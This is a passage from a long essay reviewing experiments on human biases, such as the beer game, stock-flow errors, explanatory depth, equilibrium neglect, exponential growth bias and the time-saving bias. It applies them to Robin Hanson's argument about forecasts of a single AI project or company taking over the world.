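Here α is the share of a shortage that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. Suppose a factory is 30 cases short, new beer takes three weeks to arrive, and the player corrects two thirds of the shortage each week. If β is 1, the player orders an extra 20 cases in the first week, about 7 in the second and 2 in the third, which nearly eliminates the shortage once they arrive. If β is 0, the player ignores the beer already on order and orders 20 extra cases in each of the three weeks, for a total of 60, twice what the factory needed.

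The average β, the share of goods on order that a player took into account, was 0.34, and only five players had one above two thirds. The Grizzly team's factory player, whose β was zero, ordered 50 cases a week at the peak and later had 69 cases in stock while the distributor was buying about five a week. The Suds team's factory player counted everything on order, and the factory's orders rose less than the distributor's did, which shows that one careful player could dampen the swing in orders.

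After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a rise to between about 12 and 40 cases, then a steep fall. They blamed the customers for demanding more beer and then changing their minds. Some refused to believe the true figures, and few suggested that their own decisions had caused the trouble. Participants in the weak-link game made a similar mistake when they blamed the speaker for a failure caused by the group's size. In both cases people blamed a person or an outside event and missed the effect of the players' reactions to each other.

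In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player how customer demand would vary and removed the usual business reasons for orders to fluctuate. Orders still fluctuated more the further a player was from the customers, which supply-chain researchers call the bullwhip effect. Unexpected demand therefore doesn't explain the result. People also make this error when they play alone. In an earlier experiment by Sterman, each player made all the investment decisions for a simulated economy, with complete information and no time limit. Players still forgot investments they had already set in motion, and produced large cycles of boom and bust.

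The disturbance in the beer game grows as it travels, so anyone who expected it to dissipate would badly underestimate the swings at the factory. Sterman didn't ask players to predict how the disturbance would spread, but their sketches of customer demand give a hint of what they believed. Players at the factory end, who had seen the largest swings, also drew the largest swings in demand. They seem to have assumed that large swings must have a large cause, as they would if disturbances never grew along the way.

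### Counting the people in a shop

Forgetting beer that is on its way is one example of a general difficulty with quantities that build up over time. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 graduate students, all of whom had studied calculus, a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for half an hour. About 95 percent could say when the most people entered and when the most left. Only 44 percent could say when the most people were in the store, and 31 percent when the fewest were.

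The question needs no calculation. The number of people in the store rises as long as more enter than leave, so it peaks in minute 13, when the two lines cross. But 29 percent chose minute 8, when the number entering exceeded the number leaving by the most. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, meaning that people expect a total to rise and fall with the flow into it.

Participants kept misjudging accumulation even when researchers simplified the graph, tried other displays and motivated them to do well. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* argues in response that graphs with axes may have hidden what participants understood. If that's right, people may handle accumulation better in a shop than on paper. But many people judge technologies and economies by reading graphs, so a difficulty with graphs would matter too.

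Cronin and colleagues point to climate change as a practical case. People emit greenhouse gases about twice as fast as natural processes remove them, so the amount in the air will keep rising, even if emissions fall, until emissions are no higher than removals. Most adults in earlier experiments thought the amount in the air would fall as soon as emissions did.

The same reasoning can lead people to misjudge a company in either direction. Suppose a company adds 100,000 chips to its data centers in one year, 80,000 the next and 60,000 the year after, and retires 20,000 a year. Its purchases are falling, but its total goes from 80,000 to 140,000 to 180,000. Someone relying on the correlation heuristic would say its computing power was shrinking. Another company might win more customers each month than the month before but lose even more than it wins, and the same person would think it was growing.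 By Hahn and Harris's standard, a researcher who tested people on only one of these examples couldn't say whether they generally see too much growth or too little.

### One actor's reach

If people expect the effects of a company's medicines to fade as they pass from patients to insurers to rival firms, they will expect the company to change society less than it does. Hanson's futurists supposedly make the opposite mistake and credit one group with too much influence. The dissipation effect therefore can't by itself explain why somebody would expect a single AI project to take over the world, and it should make that expectation rarer. It fits better with the hypothesis that people underestimate how much a small group can change.

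Disturbances elsewhere can also affect a company. Suppose a fire destroys the only plant that makes a chemical needed by the company's chip supplier. Someone who expects disturbances to fade as they spread will underestimate the threat to the company, and so will see it as more self-sufficient than it is. The same expectation could lead people to underestimate both the company's effects on the rest of the world and the world's effects on the company. White's participants judged species, so it is a guess that people reason this way about companies.

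The dissipation effect might contribute to Hanson's error in another way. A person who believes that influence fades along a chain, but still expects a radically different future, has to imagine an actor that doesn't rely on chains. An AI that runs its own factories and commands its own army would reach everyone directly. Perhaps some futurists imagine self-sufficient groups because they can't picture a large change spreading through people who each pass on part of it. Researchers could test this by asking the same people about food webs and about takeovers.

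How far the lake findings apply to societies depends on why people expect effects to fade. White predicted that people would expect this in any *physical* system they can think about in terms of influence and resistance. People also talk about politics in those terms, and may picture it the same way. But unlike animals in a lake, voters and regulators can deliberately act to limit a company's influence. Someone who expects that influence to fade may have good reason to think they will step in, and experiments on food webs can't show whether that expectation is too strong.

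The beer game is closer to a society because its players react to each other, though they can't change prices, find another supplier or talk. Sterman thought the problem in real markets was that nobody sees everyone else's orders. He doubted that real managers forget their own. A firm that builds offices or makes machine tools may know exactly what it has started but not how much its competitors have, and the results arrive together years later. Even a forecaster with a perfect memory would therefore overestimate what one new factory will add to a market if several others are already under construction.

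## Experiments and surveys on reliance on other people's knowledge and reactions

A company that builds a new factory relies on other people's knowledge, because others designed the motors and know how to make the chips that control them. It also relies on other people's reactions, because its profits depend on what rivals and customers do once the factory opens. Hanson explains futurists' supposed bias by proposing that minds shaped by life in small tribes have not adjusted to so much reliance on others. Psychologists have tested whether people notice how much of what they seem to know is actually known by others, and economists have tested whether people foresee how others will react to a change.

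### How a zipper works

Someone who uses a zipper every day may think they know how it works, but struggle to explain how the slider locks the teeth together. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote step-by-step explanations, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They also rated their understanding again on the same scale.

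Participants rated their understanding of how things work lower after trying to explain it. The psychologist Steven Sloman told Gareth Cook, in *You Do Not Think Alone*, that the first ratings averaged around the middle of the scale, so participants hadn't claimed to be experts. In two of the original studies, ratings fell by about half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely they varied. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals.

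Keil proposes that people recognize what kind of thing a device is and what it does, and mistake this for knowing how it does it. People may also answer an easier question than the one the experimenter meant. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a speaker who asks how it works. That person wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio waves carry sound.

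Other researchers have found the same drop many times, though it is sometimes small. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) reports three studies with 607 people. The average rating for zippers and flush toilets fell from 3.38 to 3.13 in the second study, and ratings fell from 4.22 to 3.82 in the third.

The drop shows that people changed their minds about themselves, but not which rating was right. Körner and colleagues had five trained students read the explanations and score them on the same scale. In the second study, the judges' average was about 3.5, slightly higher than the participants' first ratings. By that standard, people had judged themselves about right at first and too harshly afterwards. In the first study, the judges scored explanations of devices well below the participants' first ratings only when the participants had just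 imagined having the power to choose who could move into their apartment. The judges may have been lenient, but without an outside score, researchers can't tell whether people were overconfident at first or discouraged by a hard task.

Power did not reliably increase the illusion in the second and third studies, so they give no reason to think that company founders are especially prone to it. Earlier experiments by Alter and colleagues had suggested that abstract thinking makes the illusion worse. Hanson claims that people picture the far future abstractly and neglect the details, so if abstract thinking does have this effect, people might overrate their understanding most when they think about distant events. In the same two studies, Körner and colleagues found no reliable connection between abstract thinking and the illusion, and they judged the earlier evidence weak.

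Education may change which topics people think they understand better than they do. Gaviria and Corredor cite research by Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as thermodynamics or programming, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. A software engineer with this tendency would overestimate their understanding of the work an AI company does itself, but be more realistic about their understanding of its suppliers' work. The engineer would then overestimate what the company can do, but still see that it depends on its suppliers.

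### Knowledge in other people's heads

Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested more directly whether people confuse their own knowledge with other people's. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), participants read about invented natural phenomena. For example, a participant might read about a newly discovered rock that glows. The text wouldn't explain the glow, but would say either that scientists understood it or that they didn't yet. Participants rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomenon, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. Nearly 700 volunteers took part in the four experiments, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Believing That Others Understand Helps Us Feel That We Do, Too*.

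Participants felt they understood a phenomenon better when scientists had explained it, but this effect disappeared when the scientists kept their explanation secret. Secrecy doesn't make a phenomenon harder to understand, so participants seem to have responded to whether they could access the explanation, rather than taking the scientists' success as a sign that the phenomenon was easy to understand. Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) calls this a "community of knowledge", in which people blend the expertise they see in others into their assessment of themselves.

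A similar confusion could make a contractor's abilities look like those of the company that hires it. Suppose a company that designs medicines hires a contractor to run its clinical trials. Its managers can phone the contractor whenever a problem comes up, so they may feel that the company knows how to run a trial. An outside observer might also count running trials among the company's abilities. The company can get trials run while the contract lasts, so the managers and the observer might discover their mistake only if the contractor left. But Sloman and Rabb asked people about their own understanding, so it is a guess that observers make the same mistake about an organization.

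Fullerton, Sloman and Chan predicted that people in China would also show the effect, and found in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture* that they did. This result fits an explanation that should apply to people everywhere, like Hanson's, better than one based on Western individualism. But Henrich's theory is about who gets credit for inventions, and people in different cultures could share this confusion about knowledge while giving inventors very different amounts of credit.

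Counting other people's knowledge as one's own can also be sensible. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, points out that most people's understanding of the world is coarse and full of gaps, and that scientists may not be so different. Science still works because scientists have learned to use what others understand. Sloman and Rabb didn't ask participants what they could explain without other people's help, so some may have rated what they could find out.

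*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they "know" whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. It predicts that illusions of deep understanding will grow as access becomes easier.

### Voting against a useful tax

Equilibrium neglect means judging a change by its direct effect while ignoring how other people will adjust to it. In a simple example, two factories share a lake. Cleaning its waste costs each factory 2 and is worth 6 to the other. Without a tax, the factories are in what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by not cleaning, whatever the other does, so neither cleans and both get 0, although both would get 4 if both cleaned.

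The government now proposes to charge 1 to a factory that cleans and 4 to a factory that doesn't. The table shows what the first factory gets in each case. The table's last column is for a different rule, described below.

| What the factories do | No tax | Tax | Priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Only the first cleans | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Only the second cleans | 6 | 2 | 3 |
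| Neither cleans | 0 | −4 | 0 |

The tax lowers every number in the "no tax" column. An owner who assumes that both factories will behave as before compares 0 with −4 and votes against the tax. But under the tax, a factory that cleans gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cleans, and −3 instead of −4 if it doesn't. Cleaning is better either way, so both factories clean and each gets 3, compared with 0 without the tax.

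An owner can support the tax without being certain that the other owner would clean under it. If she would clean under the tax and thinks the other owner would do so with probability q, she can expect 3q − 3(1 − q), or 6q − 3, which is more than 0 if q is above 50 percent. If she also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other owner would clean without the tax, she can expect 1.2 without it by not cleaning. She should then support the tax only if q is above 70 percent. A voter can therefore oppose a useful change because she is too hopeful about how others behave now or too gloomy about how they would behave afterwards.

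In *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018) had people choose between a prisoner's dilemma and the same game with a tax that encouraged cooperation. A majority preferred to stay in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers attributed this to participants noticing what the tax would cost them but underestimating how far it would lead others to cooperate.

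*A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026) also found that most people voted against a change that would have left them better off. In the experiment, 1,104 participants played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, then voted on whether to switch to a new, taxed game for the next five. 72.5 percent voted against switching. The instructions never used words such as "tax", so dislike of taxes can't easily explain the votes.

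Before learning which game had won the vote, participants estimated how often others would cooperate in each. Those who expected less cooperation under the tax were more likely to vote against it. Many who voted against the tax also overestimated cooperation without it. Participants might have adjusted these estimates to justify votes they had already cast, so the estimates alone don't prove that beliefs caused the votes.

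Ghidoni and colleagues got stronger evidence by changing the rules. Under a "priority" rule, a player who cooperates alone receives a prize, and a player who alone fails to cooperate pays a penalty. If both cooperate, nobody receives the prize. With a prize and penalty of 3, an owner who cleans while the other doesn't gets 1 instead of the 0 she gets now, so she can support the rule even if she thinks the other owner will never change. Some countries similarly move registered organ donors up the waiting list if they ever need an organ.

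Support rose from 27.5 percent for the tax alone to 41.7 percent for the tax combined with a priority rule, and to 70 percent for a priority rule without the tax. The increase to 41.7 percent is the clearer evidence about voters' beliefs about others. Adding the priority rule's prize and penalty to the tax doesn't change what players get if everyone cooperates, so someone who confidently expected everyone to cooperate had no reason to change their vote. Removing the tax also leaves cooperating players with more money, which could attract voters whatever they believe about others.

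Outside the laboratory, people can have better reasons to oppose a useful reform. They may not know whether they will gain from it, or may take other people's enthusiasm as a sign that they will lose. Neither worry makes sense in the factory example, where both owners face the same payoffs. Doubts about other people's intelligence are harder to dismiss. Ghidoni and colleagues cite an experiment by Nunnari and colleagues in which people supported reforms more if they believed that others could understand them. Someone who expects the other players to be confused may be predicting their behavior correctly, even if perfectly rational players would act differently. People's expectations are therefore best judged against how often people actually cooperate under each set of rules, which Ghidoni and colleagues measured by assigning the rules to some groups without a vote.

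Neglecting other people's reactions, which made these voters expect too little from a change, could make an investor expect too much. L'Huillier, Lopez and Singh (2025), in *A Behavioral Foundation for the Investment Wedge*, use the term "competition neglect" for firms' tendency to underestimate how much their rivals will invest. When they add this tendency to a standard model of the economy, firms invest too much at first and too little later. A company in the model overestimates how much of the market its new factory will win because it underestimates how many factories its rivals are about to open. The model shows what would follow from such neglect but doesn't measure how common it is.

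### Trade, prices and jobs

Hanson cited people's support for limits on trade as evidence that they overlook interdependence. In surveys, the public is more hostile to trade than economists are. *The 4 Boneheaded Biases of Stupid Voters* (Caplan, 2007) draws on a 1996 survey in which ordinary Americans and economists answered the same questions. The public tended to think that protecting domestic industry helps the economy, that saving labor is a bad idea, and that supply and demand don't govern prices.

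But Caplan's other evidence suggests that people dislike foreigners more than they underestimate trade. They understand that it would be absurd to grow all their own food, and nobody worries about California's trade balance with Nevada. During the 1980s, 28 percent of Americans told pollsters they disliked Japan, and 8 percent said they disliked England. There was an outcry over Japanese investment in the United States, even though British companies had at least 50 percent more invested there throughout the decade. If people generally failed to notice what they gain from distant suppliers, they should be as willing to restrict trade with the next state as with another country.

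In 2018, Pascal Boyer and Michael Bang Petersen offered an explanation that fits this pattern better. They argued that "folk-economic beliefs", the views about the economy held by people without training in it, come from instincts that evolved for dealing with exchange and rivalry in small groups. When people hear about trade between two countries, they think of two competing groups and see the other side's gain as their own side's loss. Boyer and Petersen, like Hanson, trace modern mistakes to life in small groups, but in their account people can oppose trade without overlooking how much they depend on it. The theory could have explained fear of British investment as easily as fear of Japanese investment, so predicting which one people will fear requires another factor, such as how foreign each country seems.

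People's beliefs about prices are closer to the mistake that Hanson attributes to futurists. A company that raises its prices may earn less, because customers can go elsewhere. Yet according to Caplan, the public tends to think that a company charges more because its chief executive has become greedier, even in industries with many firms. People who think this way credit one firm with a power that depends on what its customers and rivals do. They might also expect a company with much better technology to dictate terms to others, and forget that others could copy the technology or refuse to buy from the company.

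People who worry about jobs also often overlook how others adjust. About 95 of every 100 Americans were needed to feed the country in 1800, and 3 by the end of the twentieth century. Someone who knew only that machines would replace nearly all farm workers might have predicted permanent mass unemployment, but the workers' descendants found other things to do. Even people who work on policy can miss such effects. In a survey that Blinder discussed in a 1987 book and Caplan cites, none of the 63 environmentalists, congressional staff and industry lobbyists could explain why economists favor letting companies trade pollution permits. Economists favor it because the firms that can cut pollution most cheaply then make most of the cuts.

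Most of these comparisons use economists' opinions as the standard, which makes them weaker than a test with a known answer. The comparisons are also about the economy as a whole. A worker who opposes a labor-saving machine may be right that he will lose his job, even if he is wrong that the machine will make the country poorer.

### From poor understanding to self-sufficiency

People who don't understand what a company's suppliers do may still think it needs them. Someone who doesn't know how a chip factory works may know that very few companies can run one, and may even exaggerate how hard it is. An engineer who understands the process well might think a company could learn to do it alone. A study would support Hanson's claim more directly if it asked people how a group would manage without outsiders and compared their answers with what happened to groups that had to manage without them.

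The zipper experiments, at least those in which judges score the explanations, compare people's estimates of their own ability with how well they do unaided. But they test one person's ability to explain a device, and someone can overrate their understanding of a zipper without thinking they could make one.

Sloman and Rabb's experiment with secret explanations comes closer, because it changed whether people could draw on others' knowledge. Its result is partly reassuring, since participants no longer felt they understood more when the scientists kept the explanation to themselves. People may likewise allow for missing suppliers when told they are missing, and forget them only when nothing draws attention to them. That could explain overly optimistic forecasts about a software company with hundreds of suppliers. It explains optimism about a Mars colony less well, since anyone planning one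 knows that very little cargo will arrive.

Researchers could test this by describing real cases in which a manufacturer lost its only source of a part, for example in a fire, and asking people how long it took to restore production. Half of the participants would first try to explain how the part is made. If most people guessed too short a time, and those who had tried to explain the part guessed longer and more accurately, the results would directly link the illusion of explanatory depth to Hanson's claim.

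The voting experiments come closest to forecasting, because participants predicted what other people would do and the experimenters could check those predictions. However, they concern how effects spread, not what a group needs before it can act. A forecast of a takeover that ignores other people's reactions could be wrong in either direction, since officials might resist a company trying to seize power or join it once it seemed to be winning.

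## Experiments on estimating speed, growth and bottlenecks

Someone who remembers every supplier, rival and official a company depends on still has to estimate how long everything will take. Psychologists have tested parts of this skill with arithmetic problems that have known answers, such as how large a growing quantity will get or how much time a faster machine will save. They have also checked people's beliefs about the pace of past social change against old opinion polls.

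### Growth that compounds

*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, by Timmers and Wagenaar, gives the example of an index that stands at 3 in 1971, 7 in 1972, 20 in 1973, 55 in 1974 and 148 in 1975. The index grows about 2.7-fold every year, so if the trend continues, it will reach 22,026 in 1980. Timmers and Wagenaar expected many readers to find this figure hard to believe.

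In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria had asked people to continue such series by intuition. If a quantity really grows by a factor of e^b each year (e is about 2.718), people's answers fitted a factor of

α · e^(βb).

Someone whose α and β both equalled 1 would be exactly right. For most people, α was 1 or a little above, but β was only about 0.2 when they saw numbers and about 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the example, where b is 1, a person with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 would expect the index to grow by 22 percent a year instead of 172 percent. They would predict about 400 for 1980 instead of 22,026, a level they wouldn't expect until 2000. Seeing more of the series doesn't help, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*.

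People estimate growth more accurately when they see it inverted, as a falling series. Rising prices, for example, can be shown as the shrinking number of liters of gasoline a dollar buys. When Timmers and Wagenaar showed students falling series, the typical β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students were about right. Other students estimated when a falling series would reach a certain level. The right answer was always 1980, and even students at the edge of the worst quarter answered 1980 or 1982. People might therefore date a company's progress more accurately if they saw the falling cost of each design instead of the rising number of designs.

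People make similar mistakes when they have money at stake and time to use a calculator. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, Levy and Tasoff gave 569 Americans a week to answer questions online and paid them for accuracy. In one question, participants had to name the fixed sum that $100 would match after growing by 10 percent per period for 20 periods. The answer is $673. Someone who ignores compounding adds $10 each period, answers $300, and would expect the $100 to take 57 periods to reach $673.

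A third of participants ignored compounding entirely, and only 4 percent allowed for it fully. On the questions where the researchers expected answers to be too low, the typical answer was about 30 percent below the correct one. More educated people did no better, and a graph of the growth made no difference. But about three quarters could work out what $100 would be worth after a single period at 4 percent, so most understood percentages. The error is fairly small when growth is slow. At 5 percent for 20 periods, someone who ignores compounding gives an estimate that is 25 percent too low. The bias therefore matters most for something that grows fast for a long time, as believers in a local takeoff expect an AI project to do.

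People can misjudge exponential growth without realizing they need help. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017), participants were overconfident about their answers to questions about such growth, and about how well they could answer them with a spreadsheet. The bias doesn't seem to apply to trends in general. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 participants extended straight-line trends precisely and with little bias, but underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy.

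People also underestimate exponential growth when something spreads through a society. *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (2020) reports that the more people underestimated future infections, the more optimistic they were about the economy and their own finances. Underestimating the growth in cases may have led them to underestimate the economic effects, but the correlation doesn't prove this.

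When a quantity shrinks, ignoring compounding makes the decline look faster than it is. A cost of $100 that falls by 20 percent a year is $41 after four years, but someone who subtracts $20 each year expects it to be $20. Levy and Tasoff found that people overestimated declines in this way when told the percentage. Timmers and Wagenaar showed students the falling numbers instead, and the students tended to underestimate steep falls. People may therefore expect a technology to become cheap too soon or too late depending on whether they hear a percentage or look at past prices.

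Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that researchers have documented exponential growth bias in many contexts and populations, so it comes closer than most biases to meeting Hahn and Harris's requirement that a bias be shown across a broad range of cases. However, the problems used in these studies usually involve a quantity that keeps growing at the same rate. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, point out that most real growth eventually reaches a limit. If the share of households with a new device goes from 10 to 20 to 40 percent, continued doubling would take it to 80 percent and then to an impossible 160. Someone who expects growth to slow may therefore be right over the next decade even if they are wrong about the next year.

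### Which step to speed up

A manager can speed up only one of two production lines, each of which has to make 1,200 units. Line A would go from 30 units an hour to 40, and line B from 70 to 110. When the psychologist Ola Svenson gave people problems like this in 2011, most chose line B, but speeding up line A would save more time. Line A would take 30 hours instead of 40, saving 10 hours, while line B would take 10.9 hours instead of 17.1, saving 6.2 hours.

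This mistake is an example of the time-saving bias, in which people overvalue making a fast process faster and undervalue improving a slow one. Svenson, Gonzalez and Eriksson (2014), in *Modeling and debiasing resource saving judgments*, explain it with the formula for the time saved. If U is the number of units, P₁ the old speed and P₂ the new one, the saving is

U/P₁ − U/P₂ = U × (P₂ − P₁) / (P₁ × P₂).

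Some people compare only the increases in speed, which are 10 units an hour for line A and 40 for line B. Others compare the proportional increases, which is a better rule but still favors line B. The formula requires dividing the increase by both speeds, which neither group does.

In their first experiment, Svenson and his coauthors told 29 psychology students that one production line had gone from 40 units a month per worker to 60, and asked how fast a second line, now at 80, would have to go to save as much work. The right answer is 240, but the average answer was 107. When the second line was the slower one, students guessed too high. To match a line that had gone from 70 to 110, a line at 30 needs to reach only about 36, but they said 58.

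The arithmetic is the same for two steps of one job when the second can't start until the first has finished. Suppose a company's software designs 70 compounds an hour and an outside laboratory tests 30 an hour. For 1,200 compounds, designing takes 17 hours and testing takes 40, for a total of 57. Infinitely fast software would save 17 hours, and so would a laboratory that tested about 53 compounds an hour. If the laboratory can start as soon as the first designs arrive, the job takes little more than the 40 hours of testing, and faster software saves almost nothing.

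A person with the time-saving bias would therefore expect too much from a company that keeps improving its fastest step, and too little from a faster laboratory. They would also be surprised that, according to the bottleneck formula, going from tenfold to unlimited speed may hardly matter. However, Svenson's participants compared separate production lines, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would have made the same mistake about consecutive steps.

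Svenson, Lindholm Öjmyr and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive bias and attitude distortion of a priority decision*, tested the bias on a choice a health official might face. Two emergency rooms each treated 5,000 patients a month. Reorganizing the slower one would raise the number of patients each doctor treated in ten hours from 15 to 30, and reorganizing the faster one would raise it from 25 to 55. Reorganizing the slower room would save about 1,670 hours of doctors' time a month, compared with about 1,090 for the faster one. Of 204 students, 78 percent chose to reorganize the faster room.

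Political attitudes made some of these choices worse. One room was public and the other private, and the researchers swapped the labels for half of the students. When the public room was faster, 87 percent of students wrongly chose it. When the private room was faster, 69 percent still wrongly chose that one, so a preference for public health care can't explain most of the errors. Most students who chose wrongly gave a mathematical reason, and students who scored higher on a short reasoning test did worse. After an explanation of how to calculate the hours, only 6.3 percent corrected their choice. Some may have disliked admitting a mistake because they had already written down reasons for their first choice.

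Practice helps a little. In an early study, Svenson trained people for two and a half hours a day for a week by telling them the right answers, and they learned very slowly. In the 2014 experiments, students were first asked about two improvements to the same line. For 1,000 units, going from 20 units a month per worker to 40 saves 25 months of work, while going from 40 to 60 saves about 8. This comparison reduced the bias but didn't remove it. A forecaster who writes down the hours each step takes, instead of its speed, only has to subtract to find the time saved.

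The bias may come from a rule that usually works. According to The Psychologist, Svenson thinks people learn to trust comparing proportions because it gives the right answer when both options start from the same speed. The rule would work for two software companies that start from the same speed, but it would mislead someone comparing a software company with a hospital that starts from a different speed.

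### Plans with many steps

Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) had people choose between a gamble that depended on a single event and one that depended on a series of events. People judged the probability of the series to be too close to the probability of each event in it. They overestimated the chance that every event would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

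For example, suppose a bag contains nine red marbles and one white one, and a player wins by drawing red seven times in a row, putting the marble back each time. The chance of winning is 0.9⁷, or 48 percent, so betting on a coin toss is slightly better. Someone who thinks mainly of the 90 percent will prefer the marbles. Now suppose only one marble in ten is red, and the player wins by drawing at least one red marble in seven tries. The chance of winning is 52 percent, slightly better than the coin, but someone who thinks mainly of the 10 percent will choose the coin.

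A company that needs parts from seven suppliers, each 90 percent likely to deliver on time, has only a 48 percent chance of starting on time. If seven companies each have a 10 percent chance of curing a disease this decade, there is a 52 percent chance that at least one will. People who make both errors Bar-Hillel found would expect too much of one company with many suppliers and too little of an industry with many companies. Hanson's futurists supposedly also give one group too much credit, but errors in combining probabilities could lead someone to do this even if they knew about every supplier and didn't tend to imagine groups as self-sufficient.

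In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom found that people overestimate the chance that several events will all happen, whether the events are repeated or different and whether or not one causes the next. People's strategies varied with the situation, but all of them led to overestimates. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) considered the hypothesis that people take a kind of weighted average of the separate probabilities. If they do, their estimate of a plan's chance of success can't fall below the lowest of those probabilities, even though the true chance keeps falling as the plan gets longer.

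Real plans differ from draws of marbles in ways that can make a high estimate reasonable. If all seven suppliers use the same port and are rarely late except when it has delays, they will mostly be on time or late together, and the chance that all are on time may be close to 90 percent. A company can also try again when a step fails. If every attempt has an independent 90 percent chance of working and the company can try each step twice, each step has a 99 percent chance of success and the whole plan has a 93 percent chance. But second attempts take time, so a planner who rightly expects success might still predict too early a date.

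### How fast society seems to have changed

Someone who thinks society changed quickly in the past may expect the next company or political movement to change it quickly too. In *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change*, Mastroianni and Dana (2022) studied what Americans believe about changes in public opinion. They collected 51 questions that pollsters had asked at least twice, ten or more years apart. Each of 943 participants estimated how people had answered 20 of these questions in the earliest and latest polls.

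Mastroianni's own account of the research, *You're probably wrong about how things have changed* (Experimental History), reports that the average participant overestimated the change on 57 percent of the questions, underestimated it on 20 percent and got its direction wrong on another 20 percent. For example, participants thought support for banning handguns had grown since 1987, but it had fallen, and they underestimated how far opposition to interracial marriage had dropped. Older participants, who had lived through more of the changes, did no better than younger ones. A second study suggested that people rely on a stereotype of a very conservative past and a much more liberal present.

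People may also infer too much from what a powerful person or institution does. Many participants thought Americans had turned against immigration, and Mastroianni suggests they inferred this from Donald Trump's election in 2016, but attitudes to immigrants improved during his campaign. Mastroianni also cites a study by Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck, who surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage in 2015. People's own support didn't change, but they thought others had become more supportive. They therefore overestimated how much one court's decision had changed public opinion, whereas White's participants expected effects in a food web to fade with distance.

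Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, dispute the conclusion that people have little idea how attitudes have changed. They reanalyzed Mastroianni and Dana's data along with two other surveys, with 2,236 participants in total. In all three, perceived changes correlated fairly well with actual changes, at 0.71 or 0.72, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. When individuals thought an attitude had changed, they got the direction right 70 percent of the time.

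These results are compatible with Mastroianni and Dana's, because a person who thought every change was twice as large as it was would have a correlation of 1 and still badly overestimate the pace of change. But Mastroianni and Dana counted the average estimate as wrong on 49 of 51 questions because it differed from the actual change by more than chance could explain. With about 370 people answering each question, even small errors can meet that standard.

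Vartanova and colleagues also found that people tend to underestimate the speed of the fastest changes, such as the growth in support for gay marriage. If people overestimate the speed of most changes but underestimate that of the fastest, they may be guessing a middling pace when they don't know the real one. Hahn and Harris warn that researchers who study too few cases can mistake this pattern for a bias in one direction.

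In 2023, the Forecasting Collaborative published the results of tournaments in which teams of social scientists predicted measures such as life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias over the following months. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical models, one of which just predicted the historical average. This comparison doesn't show whether the teams tended to overestimate or underestimate the speed of change. Predicting the historical average also works well when a measure barely changes in a year, but it would work badly for a measure of technology that doubles every year.

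### Opposite errors in one forecast

Each of these errors can make change look too fast in some cases and too slow in others.

| What people estimate | Change looks too fast | Change looks too slow |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding | A cost falls by a stated percentage each year | A quantity grows by a constant percentage |
| Time saved | A fast step gets faster | A slow step gets faster |
| Chance of success | Every step of one plan must work | One success among many attempts is enough |
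| Past changes in attitudes | Most questions | The fastest changes |

People may underestimate or overestimate how much a fast-growing company with slow partners will achieve, depending on whether the partners have reached their limit. Suppose a company designs 10 medicines this year and doubles that number every year, but hospitals can start trials of at most 40 new medicines a year. In two years, the company will design 40, and all of them can enter trials. Someone who expects the number to rise by only 10 a year, and who forgets about the hospitals, will predict that 30 enter trials, which is too low. In five years, the company could design 320, but only 40 could enter trials. The same person would predict 60, which is too high. Someone who understood compounding but forgot the hospitals would predict 320.

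Exponential growth bias therefore matters most while the hospitals have spare capacity. Once they are full, extra designs don't increase the number of trials. The errors that matter then are overvaluing the faster software and overestimating the chance that every partner delivers on time, and both make change look too fast. For a fast-growing company that depends on slow partners, these errors should outweigh exponential growth bias unless the company is still small. This conclusion comes from arithmetic, since none of these experiments tested growth and a slow partner together.

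The hospitals may also get faster. If they expand from 40 trials a year to 60, 50% more medicines can enter trials, whereas doubling the speed of the company's software adds none. Svenson's students undervalued this kind of improvement. So a forecaster who correctly allowed for slow hospitals might still expect change to come later than it would once someone started to speed them up.

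## Historical data on how much individuals and small groups change

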